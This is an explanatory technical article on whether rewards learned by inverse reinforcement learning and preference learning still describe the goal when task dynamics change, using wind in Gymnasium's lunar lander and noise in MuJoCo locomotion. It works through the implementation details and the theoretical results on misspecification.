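# Testing learned rewards in control tasks with altered dynamics: wind in lunar lander and noisy transitions in locomotion

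## What is being tested when a control task's dynamics are altered?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what they do or choose. In the older approach, an engineer writes the goal as a formula, which is hard to get right. In reward learning, the person demonstrates the task, or watches two attempts and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses these data to estimate a reward, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. A machine can then train to collect as much of that reward as possible.

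Researchers often test reward-learning methods in simulation, where they can write the true reward themselves, hide it from the algorithm, and then check how close the estimate came. They can make this test harder by altering the simulated physics. For example, they might blow wind at a landing spacecraft, add random jolts to a walking robot's movements, or give the teacher a wrong idea of how strong the engines are. The goal stays the same while the effects of actions change, and the experiment tests whether the learned reward still describes the goal.

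### The basic terms, on a lander

Lunar lander is a small two-dimensional task in Gymnasium, an open-source library of simulated environments. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. Its *state* describes its situation at one moment. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page lists eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for angle, one for rate of turn, and two that record whether each leg touches the ground. At every step the pilot picks an *action*. In the basic version, the choices are to fire the left, right or main engine or do nothing.

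The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. For the lander, this rule includes gravity, engine thrust, and wind if it is turned on. The rule may be partly random, so that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, which is called a stochastic transition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions given the state.

The *reward* is the number of points earned at each step, and the *return* is the total over a whole attempt (many algorithms count later rewards a little less). In the standard task, the reward rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, a safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. A return of 200 counts as solving the task. These terms define a good landing without reference to gravity or wind,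 which affect the reward only through the dynamics.

The other common test tasks are simulated walking and running robots. They run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that DeepMind acquired in 2021 and made open source in 2022. Gymnasium's *Hopper* page describes a single leg under a torso, which moves by applying torque at three joints. *Walker2d* adds a second leg, for six joints, and *Half Cheetah* describes a two-dimensional runner, also with six torques. The robots in *Ant* and *Humanoid* move in three dimensions. The ant has four legs and eight torques, and the humanoid has a human-like body and 17 torques. All five robots have to move forward. Hopper's reward is typical: it grows with forward speed, adds a fixed amount for every step on which the robot stays upright, and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page mentions randomness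 only in the starting state, so experimenters add any noise in the later movements themselves. They can also load a different model file, such as one with a heavier torso or a more slippery foot.

### How a learner gets a reward from a teacher

The *teacher* is the person or simulated agent whose behaviour or judgments supply the data, and the *learner* is the algorithm that infers a reward from them. When the data are demonstrations, the method is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes most IRL algorithms as a loop in which the learner adjusts its reward estimate, retrains a policy on the new estimate, and repeats until both the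 estimate and the policy settle. The reward is often a weighted sum of features. For the lander, these might be distance from the pad, speed, tilt and fuel, and the learner would then have to find the four weights.

In learning from comparisons, the teacher watches two recordings of the lander and says which they prefer, and the learner looks for a reward under which the preferred recordings tend to have the higher return. Much of the method's appeal is that people who couldn't land the craft themselves can still judge a landing. But their judgment can depend on what they believe about the physics. For example, a teacher who thinks the main engine is weak may mark down a late burn that was safe.

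Teachers make mistakes, so the learner needs some assumption about how often. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: the teacher can choose any action, but chooses better ones more often. As a formula,

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then carrying on. β sets how reliable the teacher is. Suppose the teacher can either fire the main engine or wait, and firing leads to a return 2 points higher. With β = 1 the teacher fires about 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 55%. When the teacher compares two recordings, the same formula applies with their returns in place of the Q values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) call this assumption "noisy-rationality" in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to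 Misspecified Human Models* and describe it as the typical one in reward learning. A common way to use it is to search for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Q depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. The value of firing the engine, for example, depends partly on where firing it takes the craft. A learner that infers a reward from a teacher's actions therefore has to assume which dynamics the teacher has in mind. The dynamics the teacher actually has in mind are the *believed dynamics*, and they may differ from the learner's assumption, the true dynamics, or both.

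### Why a reward should outlast a copied policy

*Behaviour cloning* is simpler than learning a reward because it fits a policy directly to the teacher's demonstrated states and actions, but that policy suits only the physics of the demonstrations. A cloned pilot fires the main engine at a certain height and speed because that was the right moment under the gravity in which the teacher flew. If gravity strengthens from the default setting of −10 to −11, the same burn may come too late. The reward still applies because the pad has not moved and crashing is still bad, so a new policy trained on it under the stronger gravity would learn to burn earlier.

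The idea that a reward remains useful when the dynamics change is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward remains good. It gives a change in the noise level of the transitions as an example. Hong and colleagues go further and argue that this is the reason to infer a reward at all, since the designer may not know in advance where the machine will have to work.

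That argument holds for the true reward. A learned reward is an estimate, and Ng and Russell pointed out that many different rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because it makes every policy optimal. The more troublesome ones look sensible. Suppose every demonstration starts straight above the pad, in still air, with no sideways drift. The craft hardly needs to tilt, so a reward with a large penalty for tilting fits the demonstrations as well as one with a small penalty. In a crosswind, the craft has to tilt to hold its position. A policy trained with the large penalty may avoid tilting and drift off, while one trained with the small penalty lands on the pad.

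Theory supports this worry. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the teacher, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one once the dynamics differ from those of training. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) is more hopeful. It gives a condition under which a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any dynamics, provided the experts share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only local changes. The two results are compatible because the negative one concerns a reward learned under one set of dynamics, and seeing the teacher act under a second set can remove the ambiguity.

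In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured how well learned rewards transfer to new dynamics. They generated random problems with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested the results on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The score was the largest shortfall from the best possible policy, so lower is better. IRL scored 18.18 when its demonstrations came from only one set of dynamics, and behaviour cloning scored 15.05. Optimising a new policy for the learned reward in every new environment therefore did worse than using a copied policy that never changed. When the demonstrations came in turn from ten different sets of dynamics, IRL's score fell to 3.15.

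The reward may not explain all of that improvement, since a robust imitation method that also drew on varied dynamics, but learned a single policy and no transferable reward, reached 4.91. On a second, more uneven collection of training dynamics, IRL with demonstrations from each in turn scored 19.59, about the same as plain cloning at 20.01, but letting the learner choose where to ask for demonstrations lowered the score to 12.63. These problems are tiny compared with lunar lander, so Villin and colleagues could solve them without approximation and with a teacher who behaved as the learner assumed. Poor training or a confused teacher is therefore unlikely to explain why single-environment IRL failed.

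### Four places where a mismatch can enter

A *dynamics mismatch* is any difference between two sets of dynamics that the learning method treats as the same. An experiment involves several sets: the dynamics the teacher believes in, those that act on the teacher's lander, those the learner assumes, and those the final policy runs in. The lander's wind setting alone can produce four different mismatches, depending on whether the teacher expects the wind, whether the learner models it, and when it blows.

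First, **the teacher's beliefs may be false**. If the wind blows from the right and the teacher flies as though the air were still, the craft will keep landing to the left of the pad. A learner that assumes the teacher understood the conditions will infer that the teacher wanted to land there. Hong and colleagues built a similar case in which the teacher was wrong about the engines instead of the wind. The only unknown in their reward was the pad's horizontal position. Their simulated teacher overestimated the acceleration from each unit of engine power, so it used too little power to reach the pad. They also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

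**A learner can also mistake luck for intent**, even when the teacher has no false beliefs. This can happen when the teacher knows that gusts come at random but the method ignores the randomness. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) gives two forms of the standard model of a demonstration. In the simpler one, the probability of a whole flight depends only on its total reward. The form for random dynamics has an extra factor for each step, the probability of that transition given the state and action. Without those factors, only a high reward can make a flight likely. If gusts happen to carry the craft to the far edge of the pad on several recorded flights, the learner counts those flights as evidence that the teacher likes the far edge.

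In the third case, **the teacher and learner act in environments with different dynamics**, and each may model its own correctly. The teacher demonstrates in a steady crosswind and leans the craft into it. The learner's simulator has still air, where leaning achieves nothing, so a learner that interprets the demonstrations using its own dynamics may conclude that tilt is desirable in itself. Gammelli and colleagues note that an expert's optimal policy may not suit a robot with different dynamics, body or abilities, and they give this as a reason to learn a reward. That advantage holds only if the learner interprets the teacher's actions using the teacher's dynamics.

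The last possibility is that **the environment changes after the reward is learned**. Teacher and learner both act in calm air and know that it is calm, and the wind starts only after learning ends. The usual experiment is a *retraining test*. The experimenter fixes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it in the *perturbed environment* (the unaltered, or *nominal*, task with wind added), and scores that policy by the true reward. Wind makes landing harder for any policy, so a fair reference is an *oracle policy*, trained on the true reward in the same wind. Ovinnikov and colleagues retrain policies under perturbed dynamics in this way. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, test their own method on four MuJoCo tasks with changed dynamics because, they argue, classical IRL recovers only rewards tied to the training dynamics.

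Papers often call all four of these "robustness", although they test different things. Hong and colleagues use "robust" within one paper both for rewards that survive a change of environment and for algorithms that cope with a wrong model of the teacher. A method described as robust to wind could be robust in any of the four senses, and a method that handles one problem may not help with another. For example, a researcher who accurately models the teacher's mistaken ideas about the engines still can't tell how much the teacher minds tilting if no demonstration ever called for a tilt. Similarly, demonstrations from ten different environments don't remove the error if the teacher misjudges the engines in all ten.

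## How is wind added to lunar lander, and what kind of disturbance is it?

Gymnasium's lunar lander has a built-in wind that a researcher can turn on with one setting. The wind changes during a flight, but not in random gusts, and a test that uses it has to account for this. How much the wind worsens a pilot's performance also depends on the controls and the scoring, so this section describes those first.

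### The controls and the score

In the default version, the pilot picks one of four actions 50 times a second, so it can fire only one engine at a time. Gymnasium's stated reason for using discrete actions is Pontryagin's maximum principle, a control theory result implying that the best throttle setting here is always full or off. A second version takes two continuous numbers between −1 and 1. The first controls the main engine, which is off below 0 and rises from 50% to 100% power as the number goes from 0 to 1. The second controls the side engines, which are off between −0.5 and 0.5 and fire at 50% to 100% power outside that range. This lets the pilot turn and brake in the same step. Only this second version is continuous control, so a paper that just names "lunar lander" may well mean the four-action version.

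The eight numbers the pilot receives include horizontal position, which is 0 at the centre of the pad and ±1 at the edges of the screen, and height, which is 0 when the craft stands on the pad. The numbers are not all in the same units. For example, the rate of turn is in units of 0.4 radians per second, according to Gymnasium.

The source file *lunar_lander.py*, for a task that Oleg Klimov created, has the exact scoring. At each step, the program works out how good the current situation is:

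S = −100 √(x² + y²) − 100 √(vₓ² + vᵧ²) − 100 |θ| + 10 (left leg down) + 10 (right leg down)

Here x and y are the position, vₓ and vᵧ the velocities, and θ the angle in radians. The reward is the change in S since the previous step, minus 0.3 if the main engine fired or 0.03 if a side engine did. Since only changes in S count, a craft that leans into the wind loses points but regains them when it straightens up. Apart from the fuel penalty, leaning therefore doesn't lower the total reward for a flight that ends upright. Because the two velocities are in different units, one unit per second of sideways drift lowers S by 20 points, while the same speed downwards lowers it by about 13.

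The 100 points for a landing or a crash replace the usual reward on the last step. Coming to rest counts as a landing, leaving the screen counts as a crash, and a flight still going after 1,000 steps ends with neither. The craft starts about 1.4 height units above the pad, and getting down to the pad on both legs earns about 160 points. Coming to rest adds 100, and fuel for a typical landing subtracts about 30, according to a comment in the code. The total is about 230, plus whatever the pilot gains by cancelling the random push at the start. The craft doesn't have to be on the pad to earn the 100 points for landing. Stopping a little to one side loses only a few tens of points, so some flights that miss the pad still pass the 200-point threshold.

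### How the wind got into the game

Lunar lander gained optional wind in April 2022, when the task was still part of OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. *Add gravity and wind as kwarg in Lunar Lander* (jjshoots, 2022) proposed the option along with adjustable gravity, and the maintainers merged the change four days later. One commenter expected it to be useful for research on transferring policies between simulations. Another pointed out that the moon has no wind and suggested renaming the task "Lander", but the old name stayed to avoid breaking existing code.

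The library's automatic tests use a simple hand-written controller, included with the library, that can land the craft. That controller failed at the default wind, so jjshoots cut the wind to a fifteenth of its strength in those tests to let the controller land while still running the wind code.

The controller seems to have failed because it leans only once the craft is off-centre or already drifting. Its target lean is the craft's horizontal velocity plus half its horizontal position. At the default peak wind, the craft must lean about 16 degrees, or 0.28 radians, to hold still. The controller would target that lean without any drift only if the craft were 0.57 of the way from the pad's centre to the edge of the screen, which is outside the pad because the pad ends at 0.2. At a fifteenth of the wind, the offset would be only 0.04. These offsets are only a rough guide because the real wind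 changes direction before the craft could settle at either position.

### A slow swing with reversals

At step t, the sideways force is the wind power multiplied by

tanh(sin(2k(t + C)) + sin(πk(t + C)))

where k is 0.01 and C is a random whole number between −9999 and 9999, which sets where in the pattern the flight begins. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Wind is off by default. Turning it on gives a wind power of 15, and Gymnasium recommends values from 0 to 20. The program only prints a warning outside that range, whereas it refuses to run unless gravity is between −12 and 0.

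The first sine wave repeats every 314 steps and the second every 200, or about 6.3 and 4 seconds. When both peak together, their sum is 2, and tanh(2) is 0.96, so the force never exceeds 96% of the set power. The combined wind reverses direction about every 122 steps, or 2.4 seconds. Roughly every 11 seconds, the waves cancel and the wind nearly stops. The force changes by at most about 5% of the set power per step.

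jjshoots chose this formula because it never repeats exactly, and described it as a simpler alternative to a Dryden wind field, a standard model of turbulence in aviation, or Perlin noise, a common recipe for smooth randomness. It does come very close to repeating. Seven cycles of the slower wave take 2,199 steps and eleven of the faster take 2,200, so the pattern returns almost unchanged every 44 seconds. Most of the 20,000 or so possible values of C are therefore near-copies of others.

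There is also a twisting force, called turbulence in the documentation. Despite its name, it changes slowly, because the code uses the same formula as for the wind, with a separate random offset. Its default power is 1.5, and the recommended range is 0 to 2. At its peak under the default setting, it twists an upright craft roughly a third as hard as a side engine that fires at every step.

The program applies the wind as a horizontal force at the centre of the craft. The force doesn't depend on the craft's height, angle or speed, so it keeps accelerating a craft that is already drifting downwind, whereas real wind would accelerate it less and less. Both the wind and the twist stop as soon as either leg touches the ground. Their time counters pause too, so if the craft bounces, both resume where they left off.

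Based on the size and density of its parts in the code, the craft has a mass of about 4.96 in the simulator's units, so it weighs about 49.6 under default gravity. The default wind peaks at a force of 14.5. A side engine that fires at every step pushes with an average force of only 12 and also turns the craft, so the pilot has to tilt it and use the main engine to counter the wind.

Published experiments have used different wind strengths. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (Yang, 2026) set the wind power to 5. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) started at 10 and let the power drift within the recommended range while its algorithm searched for good policies. The last two columns of the table below follow from the masses and forces in the code.

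| Wind power | Where it comes from | Peak force, as a share of the craft's weight | Lean needed to hold still at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jjshoots, for the automatic tests | 2% | 1° |
| 5 | Yang | 10% | 6° |
| 10 | Gallotta and colleagues, starting value | 19% | 11° |
| 15 | Default | 29% | 16° |
| 20 | Top of the recommended range | 39% | 21° |

"Lunar lander with wind" can therefore mean anything from a nudge to more than a third of the craft's weight.

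### How this differs from noise at every step

The wind can push in one direction for 122 steps in a row. At the default power, this can leave an idle craft with a sideways speed of more than five units per second, enough to carry it more than half the distance from the centre of the screen to the edge. If the wind were instead a new random push of about the same typical size at each step, most of the pushes would cancel, and the craft's sideways speed after 122 steps would typically be about half a unit per second.

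The wind may not average out over a single landing. A descent of about 120 steps that coincides with a single gust gets an average push of about three quarters of the set power, all in one direction. If the same descent starts half a gust later, the wind reverses midway and the average push is close to zero. The pushes to the left and right balance out only over many flights with different offsets.

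Gallotta and colleagues simulated 1,000 changes of wind setting and found a correlation of −0.9 between changes in wind power and changes in where the craft hit the ground. This suggests that the wind's pushes do not cancel out over each descent. If they did, a stronger wind would be unlikely to move the landing point so consistently to one side.

Lunar lander has stochastic transitions even with the wind off, because engine thrust varies randomly from step to step. When the main engine fires, the program picks its thrust at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average and adds a random sideways kick of up to a quarter of the average. The side engines vary too. Turning on the wind adds a second, slower disturbance. To study independent noise in this task, a researcher could vary the engine noise and leave the wind off.

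### A pilot who can't see the wind

The eight numbers do not include the wind, so two flights can reach exactly the same position, speed and angle, with the same engine about to fire, and then drift in opposite directions because gusts are pushing them from opposite sides. Once the program has drawn its two offsets, they fully determine the wind, and a pilot who knew them could predict every gust. The wind looks random only to someone who sees the eight numbers without the offsets.

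The hidden wind violates the assumption, common to most reward-learning methods, that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Here, the recent past also helps predict the next state. If the craft has just drifted right for no visible reason, it will probably keep drifting right for another second. A learner that treats the disturbance at each step as independent will count one gust as dozens of unrelated random events, even if it correctly allows for random transitions.

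A pilot can work out the wind only by comparing the craft's motion across steps. With the engines off, the change in sideways speed from one step to the next gives the wind almost exactly. At the default peak, this change is about 0.06 units per second per step. The main engine's random sideways kick can reach 0.09, so while that engine is firing, the pilot needs several steps to tell wind from engine noise. A policy that receives only the current eight numbers can't make this comparison. It can react once the craft is moving sideways, but it can't counter a gust that has only just begun. Gallotta and colleagues evolved policies of this kind, each a grid of 32 weights that turned the eight current numbers into a choice among the four actions. Giving a policy the last few observations, or some form of memory, would make the wind partly visible to it.

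Even a modest wind makes training harder. Yang trained policies on the game's own reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the four-action version and ten training runs per condition. In calm air, the policies brought the craft to rest in 98.8% of test flights. Policies trained and tested at wind power 5, with the default turbulence, did so in 81.2%. These windy runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points, and two of the ten never reached 90% during training. With the deep Q-network, another standard algorithm, the success rate fell from 57.2% in calm air to 25.2% in wind.

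All of these policies trained on the true reward, so a low score in wind can come from a failed training run even when no learned reward is wrong. Yang's figures come from a third of the default wind power. Training failures should be at least as common at the default, so a study there would need several oracle policies as its reference.

Yang also proposed a method that trains without any reward, using hand-written target speeds for the craft. It reached 84.6% when trained in wind. Policies trained only in calm air reached 72.5% in wind. In most of their failures, the craft was still in the air when the 1,000 steps ran out. Papers that report only average points would show these flights as low scores, without distinguishing them from crashes.

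### Why version 2 and version 3 can give different results

Version 2 of the task drew the offset C only once, when the researcher created the environment, so each flight began with the wind where the previous flight had left it. Version 3, released in October 2024 with Gymnasium 1.0.0, draws a new offset at every reset so that consecutive flights are statistically independent. The same release fixed a second bug, in which the program didn't fully clear the old simulated world between flights, so supposedly identical runs could differ.

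This doesn't make version 2 easier or harder on average, because a long training run passes through the whole pattern many times in either version. But a short evaluation of ten 200-step flights in version 2 covers one continuous stretch of 2,000 steps of wind, so error bars calculated as if the flights were independent will be wrong.

Version 2 also affects comparisons between policies, because how long one flight lasts determines which wind the next one meets. Two policies that start from the same point in the pattern will usually face different winds from the second flight on, which may explain some of the difference in their scores. Setting the environment's random seed doesn't prevent this, because version 2 draws the wind offsets from a random generator that the seed doesn't control. Yang used version 3 and fixed the seeds of the test flights, so every policy faced the same disturbances.

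## How does an error about dynamics become an error in the reward?

A one-step landing shows how a false belief about the wind can cause an error in a learned reward. A craft starts at position −1. The pilot chooses a sideways push u, the wind adds w, and the craft lands at −1 + u + w. The teacher wants to land at 0 and believes the air is still, so they choose u = 1. The real wind is w = 0.3, so the craft lands at 0.3.

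The learner has to work out which landing point the teacher wanted, and the answer depends on what it assumes about the teacher.

| What the learner assumes | Target it infers | Where its own policy lands in the wind | Where its own policy lands in still air |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wind blew and the teacher knew | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The air was still, as the teacher believed | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The teacher landed where they meant to (it sees only the landing) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
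| The wind blew and the teacher didn't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first learner has a perfect model of the wind but learns the wrong reward, only because it wrongly assumes the teacher had the same model. The second learner has the same wrong wind model as the teacher, so it learns the right reward. Its own policy drifts because it repeats the teacher's mistake, but correcting its wind model would fix that. A more accurate physics model can therefore make the learned reward worse if the learner also attributes that model to the teacher.

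In the original wind, the first three learners all land at 0.3, so a test there would give them the same score. The second learner's better reward shows only when the wind stops.

The same thing happens with a teacher who makes random slips. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance from a target θ, and the teacher is Boltzmann-rational. With enough demonstrations, the learner's estimate settles at

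θ + (wind the learner thinks the teacher expected − wind the teacher expected)

The real wind doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the first learner only because that learner assumes the teacher expected it. More demonstrations average out the slips but don't reduce the shift of 0.3.

### Where the dynamics enter the calculation

In a longer task, the teacher also has to think about what happens after the next step. Hong and colleagues describe such a teacher with the *soft Bellman equation*, which defines the value of each action through the value of the states it can lead to:

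Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over possible next states s′ and the second over actions. P gives the probability of each next state, and the discount γ makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. V, the value of a state, is a smoothed version of the highest Q among the available actions, which is why the equation is called soft. The teacher then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

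The learner searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. It has to solve the equation again for each candidate reward.

The teacher chose the recorded actions using the dynamics it believed in, but the learner puts its own assumed dynamics into the equation. If the learner's P differs from the teacher's, the learner will misjudge how much the teacher expected to gain later. The learner can only adjust the reward to make the actions look sensible again, so it learns a reward that compensates for the error in the dynamics.

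The adjustment can be large when future rewards are weighted heavily. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learner's P wrongly moves one percentage point of probability from a state worth 100 to a state worth 0. The discounted expected future value falls by 0.99. To explain the same action, the learner has to add 0.99 to the action's immediate reward, which is nearly the maximum for a step in a task where the reward is at most 1 per step.

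*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of this form for tasks with several agents. For any reward that explains the teacher's policy under the true dynamics, there is a close reward that explains the estimated policy under the estimated dynamics. At each state and action, the two differ by at most γ Σ |V(s′) (P − P̂)| plus a term for actions that the learner wrongly thinks the teacher uses, where P̂ is the estimate of P. However, many other rewards may explain the same behaviour, and the bound doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will choose a close one.

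### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the learner's model of the teacher is slightly wrong. They measured the error in the model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average, over the teacher's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its probability in the learner's model. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two agree. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, such as the true and inferred positions of the landing pad.

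Their Theorem 2 applies to any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any model of the teacher the learner might use. There is always a possible teacher who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration. The recorded actions are also the ones this teacher is most likely to take.

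Such a teacher has to be very strange. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the teacher picks a number between 0 and 1 and does best with low numbers, but overweights a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that the teacher hardly ever picks from it, so their behaviour looks almost normal. If the one recorded choice happens to be 1, the learner concludes that high numbers are best. The general proof also puts a narrow spike of probability on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

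In the one-step example, by contrast, the teacher's false belief about the wind shifts every push by the same 0.3. Theorem 2 therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable teacher, but we can conclude little from it about teachers who are wrong only about the physics.

Theorem 3 is the good news. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

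expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the divergence between the real teacher and the learner's model, averaged over the states the teacher visits.

With unlimited data, the learner's model at the true reward fits the teacher's actions worse than a perfect model would, by D nats per action. No reward can make it fit better than the perfect model, so moving away from the true reward can improve the fit by at most D. But because of the curvature, if the best-fitting reward is at distance d from the true one, it must improve the fit by at least cd²/2. So d² is at most 2D/c.

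The one-step example meets this bound exactly. In that example, c is 2β, and a wind error of 0.3 causes a divergence of β × 0.3². The bound on the squared error is then 0.09, which is the square of the learner's actual error of 0.3.

The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear is linear in the divergence only for the squared error in the parameters. If the divergence falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the error itself falls by a factor of 10.

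The concavity condition means roughly that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple case that violates it, on a three-by-three grid where going up is best for parameter values from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between. The condition also fails if some part of the reward doesn't affect the teacher's behaviour, like the tilt penalty when no demonstration calls for a tilt. Then c is close to zero and the bound is useless.

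### What the bound is worth in numbers

Corollary 4 applies this to false dynamics. For a task with finitely many states and actions, it bounds the divergence by

D ≤ 2 |A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward in one step, and Δ is the error in the dynamics. To get Δ, one adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, for the state and action where they disagree most. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because the next state's value can add up rewards over a long future, and the other because the dynamics error recurs at every later step.

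With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a dynamics error of 0.01, the bound is 800 nats. A learner that assumed the teacher chose uniformly at random among the four actions would have a divergence of at most log 4, or about 1.39 nats, so a bound of 800 is far too loose to use. At a discount of 0.9 the bound is 8 nats, which is still above 1.39. The bound falls below 1.39 nats only if the dynamics error is under about 0.0017 at a discount of 0.9, or under about 0.000017 at 0.99.

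The way Δ measures error is also a problem for simulated physics. If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to a single next state. Any two different next states then count as completely different, however close they are, and Δ takes its largest value, 2. In the one-step example, Δ is 2 for a wind error of 0.3 and also for one of 0.003, although the second shifts the inferred target a hundred times less. Random noise in the movements lowers Δ by making the two predictions overlap, but this corollary is almost useless for control tasks with little or no noise.

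The bound is still useful because it shows that the divergence goes to zero as the teacher's and learner's dynamics converge in this sense. Hong and colleagues' experiments, including those on lunar lander, are much more encouraging than the size of the bound, because the reward error shrank as the learner's model of the teacher improved.

### When a small error can reverse the reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a learner with a wrong model of the teacher is guaranteed to find a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. This is a stricter requirement than a small parameter error. They proved that almost no standard model of the teacher gives this guarantee if the dynamics are wrong. But they expected the optimal policies to be similar if the assumed and true dynamics were nearly equal.

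*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the requirement of an exact match with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is about 0.5 between two unrelated rewards, and also between any meaningful reward and one that is zero everywhere. Theorem 5 shows that if the learner's dynamics differ from the teacher's, even for one action in one state, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, so in the worst case the learned reward may be no more useful than one picked at random.

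The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose firing the engine takes the craft to one of two places, A or B, and the teacher thinks each has a 50% chance. If both places are worth 1, firing is worth 1. If A is worth −99 and B is worth 101, firing is still worth 1. The teacher behaves identically under these two rewards, so a learner can't distinguish them, however many demonstrations it sees.

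Now suppose the real chance of reaching A is 51%. Under the first reward, firing is still worth 1, but under the second it is worth −1. An error of one percentage point has turned a good action into a bad one. If the error is only a tenth of a percentage point, values of −999 and 1,001 have the same effect. Since the theorem allows any reward, there is always a pair of values extreme enough to cause this reversal, however small the error.

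The figure of 0.5 arises because the learner must give a single answer. If two opposite rewards lead to the same behaviour, any answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

Skalse and Abate also give an example without extreme values, on a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, pressing right moves the robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another might give −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, pressing right earns 1 on average under both rewards, and a teacher who has that floor in mind acts the same under either. On a floor with good grip, the robot moves only straight, so pressing left earns more than pressing right under the second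 reward.

These examples are relevant to lunar lander because its reward for a step is mostly the change in S, which depends on the state the craft reaches. But leaving the next state out of the reward doesn't remove the problem. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that you can still add γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to such a reward, where Φ is any function of the state and E is the average under the teacher's dynamics. This moves reward earlier or later without changing how the teacher ranks policies. Under other dynamics the average is different, so the added terms may no longer cancel out.

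A second result in the 2024 paper concerns small errors in the teacher's observed behaviour, whatever their cause. If β is 1 and firing is better than waiting by 0.01, the teacher fires 50.25% of the time. If waiting is better by 0.01, the teacher fires 49.75% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, yet an error of half a percentage point in the recorded frequencies is enough to make the learner mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate say this case alone is not very worrying, because a teacher is unlikely to be almost indifferent. However, they prove that excluding very small rewards doesn't help. As long as the learner considers all rewards of some fixed size, some pairs will be nearly opposite but lead to nearly the same behaviour.

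Some mistakes about the teacher are less harmful. If the learner has the wrong β, the Boltzmann model still recovers the right ranking of policies, because changing β only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their setting, if the expert is slightly more or less random than the learner assumes, or slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual error from limited data. But in Skalse and Abate's worst case, a wrong discount is as bad as wrong dynamics, and researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

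### Which assumptions divide the two results

The results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the teacher's behaviour best, while Skalse and Abate's theorem about dynamics depends on there being several rewards that the demonstrations can't distinguish. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when strong concavity should hold.

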